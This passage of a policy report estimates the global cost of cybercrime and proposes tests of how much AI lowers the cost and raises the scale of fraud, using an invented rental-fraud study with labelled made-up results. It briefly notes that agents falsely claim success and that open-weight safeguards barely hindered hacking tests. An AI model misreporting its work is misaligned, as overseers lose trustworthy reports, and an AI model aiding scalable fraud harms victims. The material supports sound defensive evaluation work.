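The business figure starts with a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome. The worst incident cost those firms an average of £8,260, which works out at $726 for each business in the country, including those that suffered no harm. The researchers then scaled this up:

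$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

They multiply by 3 to include incidents other than the worst; by 1.43 million, the number of British businesses with employees; by 1.8 to include the public sector; and by 32 because the world economy is about 32 times the size of Britain's. They round the result up to $200 billion.

The 3 is a guess, as the researchers state. The total would be about $60 billion if the worst incident accounted for the whole cost, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected firm experiences in a year were equally bad. Critics have long complained about estimates of this kind. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011) objected that very small changes to the assumed probabilities could make the British total much larger or smaller. Lukosiute and colleagues at least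 show every step, so readers can change the assumptions.

In research published by the UK Government, the consultancy KPMG estimates that significant cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. The calculation above implies only about £4.4 billion for Britain, even with the public sector included. KPMG puts the average cost of a significant attack at almost £195,000, but a few very expensive attacks could raise that average considerably.

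For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen and colleagues. It covered six kinds of cybercrime, which cost an average of $49 per adult, including those who lost nothing. The researchers adjusted this for inflation, for other kinds of cybercrime, for the number of American adults and for the size of the world economy:

$49 × 1.25 / 30% × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

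The 30% is the six kinds' share of cybercrimes against individuals. But the table accompanying this formula lists a share of 14% for 2024, because other crimes, such as cryptocurrency investment fraud, had grown. With 14%, individual losses come to about $444 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion. This total is within the published interval but nearly 50% above the headline figure.

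The prevention figure is also rough. Market researchers estimate worldwide cybersecurity spending at about $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as an approximate midpoint and assumed that half went on prevention and the rest was already included in firms' recovery costs.

### What a 20% rise would mean

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise adds $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues treat $100 billion as the threshold for catastrophic harm that some developers' safety frameworks have used. They argue that AI could plausibly cause such a rise just by making existing attacks more efficient, but they do not forecast whether it will.

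OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" implies at least $200 billion. The rise needed to reach either level depends heavily on the baseline.

| Current yearly cost | Rise needed to add $100 billion | Rise needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 200% |
| $500 billion | 20% | 40% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 20% |

Depending on where the true value lies in the confidence interval, AI might have to raise cybercrime by as little as 10% or as much as 200% before the added harm reached a developer's threshold.

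An assessment should also report extra security spending separately from victims' losses, though it is a real cost of the threat. If spending on prevention stays the same, the other $400 billion has to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. If firms respond to AI by spending $100 billion more on security and prevent every additional attack, the total still rises by 20%, although criminals gain nothing extra.

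The $500 billion total leaves out stolen intellectual property, business lost through damaged reputations, psychological harm and the suffering of people trafficked into scam centres. Lukosiute and colleagues think these harms may well exceed the ones they counted. The total is therefore hard to treat as the full cost of cybercrime, even if it is right about the costs it includes.

### What the loss figures count

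Official statistics and surveys might seem a better way to find out whether AI is increasing harm, since they record what victims say they lost. The most prominent American and global figures differ in what they count:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Fraud losses reported by American consumers | $15.9 billion in 2025 |
| FBI's complaint centre | Losses in internet crime complaints, mostly from Americans | $16.6 billion in 2024 |
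| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Survey-based estimate of money lost to scams worldwide | $442 billion in a year |
| Javelin, a research company | Scam losses in the United States | Down 45% in 2025 |

The FTC and FBI totals are similar in size, but adding them together could count the same loss twice, because a victim can report to both. The FBI also takes complaints from businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues report that the FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, of which about 256,000 involved a loss. Those losses averaged roughly $65,000 per complaint, which suggests that people who lose small amounts often don't report them. The FBI total may also include money that victims later recovered.

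Both agencies miss most victims. The head of the FBI's centre said that only 10–12% of American cybercrime victims in 2016 filed complaints with it. Multiplying the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 by ten to account for unreported crime, then scaling up to the world economy, gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of crimes, the same method would give about $70 billion. Changes in reporting rates also make trends hard to interpret. If the share of losses reported rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by 20% without any increase in crime.

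Survey researchers avoid this problem by asking a sample of people whether they have lost money. The Alliance's $442 billion is more than twice Lukosiute and colleagues' $200 billion for individuals. It is close to the $444 billion their formula gives with the 14% share, but that may be a coincidence, because scams and cybercrime are different categories.

The FTC and Javelin disagree even about the direction of change. Losses reported to the FTC rose by about 27% in 2025, from $12.5 billion the year before, while Javelin found a fall of 45%. Different definitions of a scam and greater willingness to report could each explain some of the gap. Survey totals can also swing widely because a few people lose very large sums. Suppose a survey finds 100 victims, of whom 98 lost $1,000 each and two lost $100,000 each. If the next year's sample includes only one of the large losses, the total falls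 by about a third, even if national losses have not changed.

None of these figures can isolate the harm caused by AI. The FTC's total could rise because of AI, more reporting or a new kind of investment fraud. Javelin's could fall even while AI caused harm if banks had become better at stopping payments. To separate out AI's effect, researchers would need to know what losses would have been without it.

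The FBI's count of AI-related complaints looks more promising, but it can miss some cases and wrongly include others. Victims may not realise that a model wrote the messages they received, or may blame AI for a call that a person made. Even when victims correctly identify AI use, their complaints cannot show whether the criminal would have defrauded them without it.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that total losses are too uncertain to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. They suggest choosing a representative set of attacks and tracking specific signs of change in each, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom scam operations hire. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would periodically judge whether AI had raised the damage from a type of crime by an agreed amount, such as 20%. The panel would still have to rely on judgement, but it could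 notice scam centres replacing staff with software long before national losses reflected the change.

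## Testing for scale: how an assessment could measure cost, throughput and parallelism

National loss figures are too imprecise to show whether a new model has made fraud cheaper, and they are published long after its release. A developer or government institute could measure the change sooner by running a known attack with and without the model, on simulated or consenting targets, and recording what each success costs and how many attacks one operator can manage. Most of the methods for this exist, but they are scattered across studies.

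### What current tests record

Risk analysts usually ask what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda turned these questions into a framework for AI-assisted hacking. They judge how often attackers would use a model by how reliably it does the task, then by whether it cuts costs, allows larger operations, requires little skill and helps attackers avoid defences. They judge the harm by who would use the model, whether the attack is new and how many more people could attempt it.

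Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried the framework on chatbots that answer an attacker's technical questions. They wrote 100 such questions in neutral language and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models responded to at least 90% of the questions and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because an attacker still needed technical knowledge to use the answers. The chatbots therefore saved little money and did not allow a dramatic increase in the number of targets.

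This is plausible for the chatbots of 2024, but the researchers based their rating on judgement and did not time anyone or price an attack. Agents that do the work themselves, like those in the PaperCut campaign, would rate very differently on cost and scale. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want future tests to include costs and a comparison with what attackers can do without AI. They cite METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which estimates that AI costs about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both can do.

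Safety tests in general record much less than this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or solely on a pass-or-fail result. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 143 test single exchanges instead of conversations. The review includes tests for bias and offensive language, so the 79% does not show how many tests of attacks ignore cost. Yu and colleagues suggest combining a model's failure rate with how often the situation arises in real use and how much harm each failure does. By that measure, two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk.

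*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from several countries tested AI agents on tasks that included fraud. When a task was openly malicious, an agent passed only if it refused outright. It failed whether it carried out part of a fraud or all of it, so the result contains no information about scale. An assessment of scale could use imitation tools, as this exercise did, to let an agent carry out the steps of a fraud without affecting anyone.

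Rodriguez and colleagues came closest to designing such an assessment. They distinguish between AI that makes attackers more skilled and AI that increases the speed and volume of their attacks. They propose comparing how long a task takes with and without AI, and checking whether the model can repeat it across many targets. They would use these measurements in a "cost differential score", but their published results do not include one.

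### An assessment in seven steps

1. Choose a known attack and the kind of person who would carry it out.
2. Record what the attack costs without AI, in money and in minutes of human work.
3. Measure how often it succeeds with AI at several spending limits.
4. Measure how many minutes of human work remain.
5. Increase the number of simultaneous runs until output stops growing.
6. Repeat the measurements with cheaper models and with open-weight models, which anyone can download.
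7. Report ranges, along with every limit the testers imposed.

A badly chosen task can make the rest of an assessment worthless. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that if Herley is right that scammers write implausible emails to put off sceptics, a test of convincing writing measures the wrong skill. Testers could ask investigators and former scam workers which step takes the most labour, and make sure the test includes it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers have limited time and must set priorities rather than test as many abilities as possible, even if nobody can predict which ones will matter. Setting priorities is especially important here because this assessment needs paid staff and volunteers as well as computers.

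For the baseline, people with the same skills as the chosen attacker would carry out the attack on the same kind of target, using the tools they had before general-purpose AI. For example, a security engineer would not adequately represent a petty fraudster.

#### Spending limits

Testers already know how to measure success against spending. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular let models work for much longer than usual on hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

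AISI also plotted the expected cost per success at each limit. At very low limits, few runs succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers this cost at first, but eventually the cost rises again because most of the extra money goes on runs that fail anyway. For an attacker with many targets, the best limit is the one that minimizes the cost per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, the larger limit would cost 25 times as much for six times as many successes, so each success would cost about four times as much.

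Comparing models also requires testing them at more than one limit, because raising the limit can help some models much more than others. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 a run, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on hacking challenges rose by 18.8 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.6. In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens a run on simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at that limit.

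These findings may not carry over to fraud. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a set of health questions, computation beyond the usual limit made no difference. A scammer's model gets little reliable feedback until the victim pays or stops replying, so using more computation on each conversation might achieve little.

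#### Human work and simultaneous runs

Developers usually want to know what a model can do alone, so their tests measure little of the human work that remains. To assess scale, an observer would time everything the operator does, including checking the model's false claims of success.

AISI describes running several attempts in parallel, but all at the same task, to raise the chance that at least one works. An operator with 1,000 potential victims has to attack different targets, keep track of the attempts and respond to those that go well. Testers could measure this by starting with ten targets and doubling the number until completed attacks per hour stop rising. They should then find out which resource ran out, because adding computers will not help if the operator has no time left.

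Hiring thousands of volunteers for this would be expensive. Testers could instead use simulated victims to find the maximum number of conversations, and a smaller group of volunteers to find the success rate. Simulated victims alone would not be enough, because a model playing a victim may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

#### Cheaper models

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

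The models differed much more in price than in ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the figures were $15.17 and $6.12. These comparisons leave out the tasks that the cheaper model could not solve reliably, so they overstate its price advantage on a mixed set of targets.

### An invented fraud

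Suppose the chosen attack is rental fraud, in which someone poses as a landlord in a text chat and asks for a deposit on a flat that does not exist. The actor is one person with ordinary computer skills who works eight hours a day. Volunteers agree to join a study of online conversations that may involve deception, and receive a small sum they can keep or spend. The attack succeeds if a volunteer pays the deposit from this sum. Afterwards, the researchers explain the deception and return the money.

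An hour of labour costs $12 and each attempt uses $0.30 worth of accounts. Model fees are $0.50 an attempt for a model on the developer's own servers and $0.10 for an open-weight one. Each conversation lasts an hour, but needs the operator's attention for only part of that time. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Invented results | Person without AI | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
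|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who paid, out of 200 | 30 (15%) | 24 (12%) | 20 (10%) |
| Human minutes per attempt | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of an attempt | $6.30 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Expected cost per success | $42 ($31–$59) | $10 ($7–$15) | $10 ($7–$15) |
| Conversations at once when output stopped growing | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Attempts a day | 16 | 240 | 160 |
| Successes a day | 2.4 (1.7–3.3) | 29 (20–41) | 16 (11–24) |

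Both models were less persuasive than a person, so a test of persuasion alone would be reassuring. But an operator using the hosted model would defraud 12 times as many people a day. The open-weight model persuaded the fewest volunteers, yet each success cost the same as with the hosted model.

The ranges in brackets reflect only chance variation in who paid, but the results also depend on wages. At $3 an hour, the cost per success without AI would fall from $42 to $12, compared with $7.50 for the hosted model, so AI would save the operator much less money. A proper report would give results for several wages.

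Volunteers spending a researcher's money are also likely to pay more readily than the public would. If the true success rates were a tenth of those in the table, every cost per success would be ten times higher, but the ratios between the columns would stay the same, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. This assumes that suspicion reduces success by the same proportion with and without AI.

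A table like this could also help criminals by showing them which model makes fraud cheapest. Testers can reduce this danger by publishing ratios and ranges, and giving model names and set-up details only to regulators and other institutes. Seah and colleagues identified the models in their exercise only by letters. However, outsiders cannot check a result for an unnamed model, and criminals can already compare prices and try out models for themselves.

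### What result should lead to action?

A developer or regulator could choose among several triggers. The figures in the table are examples, not proposals from any existing framework.

| Trigger | What would set it off | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price per success | A successful attack costs less than $20 | A price cut could set it off even if accounts or cashing out still limit the fraud |
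| Multiple of current throughput | One operator achieves five times as many successes as without AI | A laboratory may lack the obstacles that limit real operators |
| Yearly attributable loss | AI adds more than $100 million a year to losses | The estimate depends on guesses about the number of attackers and what they would have done without AI |
| Rise in misuse after release | Confirmed fraud per million users doubles in three months | Better detection looks the same as more fraud, and downloaded models are out of sight |

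Both models in the rental fraud would set off the price trigger and the throughput trigger. If websites limited the operator to 50 new accounts a day, and each attempt needed a new account, the hosted model would produce six successes a day and the open-weight model five, or 2.5 and 2.1 times the number without AI. Both would still set off the price trigger, but neither would reach the fivefold increase needed to set off the throughput trigger.

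Yearly losses are the measure closest to what people care about, but estimating them requires the number of attackers, which a test of the model can't measure. If each victim lost $800 and an operator worked 250 days a year, the hosted model would add about $5.3 million in yearly losses per operator, so it would take 19 such operators to pass $100 million. Official loss figures are no more reliable. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, but *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites an FTC estimate of up to $195.9 billion once unreported fraud is included.

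Such a loss is also hard to divide among developers. If three models could each have written a scammer's messages, removing any one would have prevented nothing, so each developer could truthfully say that its model made no difference. A yearly loss is therefore a better trigger for a regulator, which can set rules for all developers at once, than for a single company.

#### If every useful model lowers costs

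Almost any useful model will make some crimes cheaper, as email and translation software did. A low threshold could therefore cover every new model, including those that add nothing to what criminals already have. Comparing each model only with its rivals would avoid this problem but, like Meta's fraud test, it could miss a change that all the models share.

Testers can make both comparisons. In the rental example, the hosted model achieves 12 times as many successes as a person without AI, but only 1.8 times as many as the open-weight model. The larger ratio measures how much AI as a whole has changed this fraud, which gives banks and websites a reason to act. The smaller one measures what this release adds, which matters more for deciding what its developer should do.

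A throughput trigger could require the developer to watch for accounts running hundreds of similar conversations, and a later rise in misuse could require tighter limits. This would also be more proportionate than holding back a model because it makes rental fraud cheaper, which would deprive many honest users of it. On present evidence, combining the two triggers seems the most practical approach, because the developer can measure both throughput and misuse without estimating national losses.

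#### If criminals switch to open models

Restrictions on hosted models may push criminals towards open-weight ones. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. Restrictions can still help even if criminals switch. If the rental fraudster had to use the open-weight model, successes would fall from 29 to 16 a day, though each would cost the same. However, this benefit would shrink as open-weight models improved, and the developer would no longer see what the fraudster was doing. Restrictions are therefore easier to justify for attacks that open-weight models are clearly worse at.

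### Monitoring after release

An assessment before release cannot determine how much harm a model will do, because developers later cut prices, criminals build better tools and banks change their checks. Tests on volunteers also cannot show how often strangers will reply to a scammer or how much stolen money the scammer will keep.

No single company sees a whole fraud. A developer may see thousands of messages but not whether anyone paid. A website or telephone company sees the contact, and a bank sees the payment but often not the conversation that led to it. To estimate attempts, success rates and losses, they would have to combine their records:

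- AI developers would report how many accounts they closed for fraud, how many conversations each operation ran at once and how much human work it seemed to need.
- Websites and telephone companies would report the number of messages or calls in each known campaign, how many people responded and how many accounts or numbers the campaign used.
- Banks would report confirmed scam payments, the accounts that received them, how much money they recovered and how the victim first met the scammer.

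They could share details of confirmed campaigns without pooling everyone's conversations and bank records. They would also need to agree on what counts as a scam attempt and state when they changed their detection methods. Otherwise, a website that doubled its fraud staff could appear to have twice as much fraud.

Researchers can collect some evidence independently. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes software that poses as a potential victim and chats with scammers. The software replies only to people who make contact first, a person must approve the first ten exchanges with each one, and the researchers do not try to identify individual scammers. If researchers ran such decoys for several years, they could look for signs of automation, such as scammers replying faster or one operation holding more conversations. Decoys cannot measure how often scams succeed, because they never pay.

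### Who is best placed to act

The companies with the best information may not have the strongest reason to use it. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day, according to internal documents reported by Reuters (Horwitz, 2025). Its safety staff estimated that its platforms played a part in a third of successful scams in the United States. Yet Meta banned advertisers only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher, and charged other suspects more for their advertisements. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Meta said the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

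The documents also suggest that a platform can substantially reduce banned advertising when it tries. Horwitz and Engen Tham later reported that a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Meta disbanded the team, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Meta said the team was always meant to be temporary. The figures cover gambling and pornography as well as scams, and they measure revenue, not victims. Even so, the fall and later rise are better evidence that the team had an effect than a single count would be.

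Banks are also well placed to stop fraud, because most fraudsters have to move the money. But when victims approve a payment themselves, the usual warning signs, such as an unfamiliar device, are missing. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a Senate investigation into Zelle, an American payment network, which found that the network's three largest owner banks reimbursed victims of this kind of scam only 12% of the time in 2023. A bank that bears little of the loss has less reason to pay for prevention.

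Controls on payments, calls and accounts may well prevent more fraud per dollar than safeguards on models. In the rental example, removing the hosted model cuts successes from 29 a day to 16, while limiting the operator to 50 accounts cuts them to six. The account limit also works whichever model the fraudster uses, and against fraudsters who use none. But the example leaves out what each measure would cost and how often a company would block honest customers' accounts or payments by mistake. Deciding which measure to fund would require real estimates of both.

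This argument is strongest for fraud. A bank can do nothing about a swatting call or a campaign of threats, over which telephone companies, websites and emergency services have more control. When Grok made sexualised images of real people, one company ran both the model and the platform that published them, and it could have prevented most of that abuse by having the model refuse the requests.
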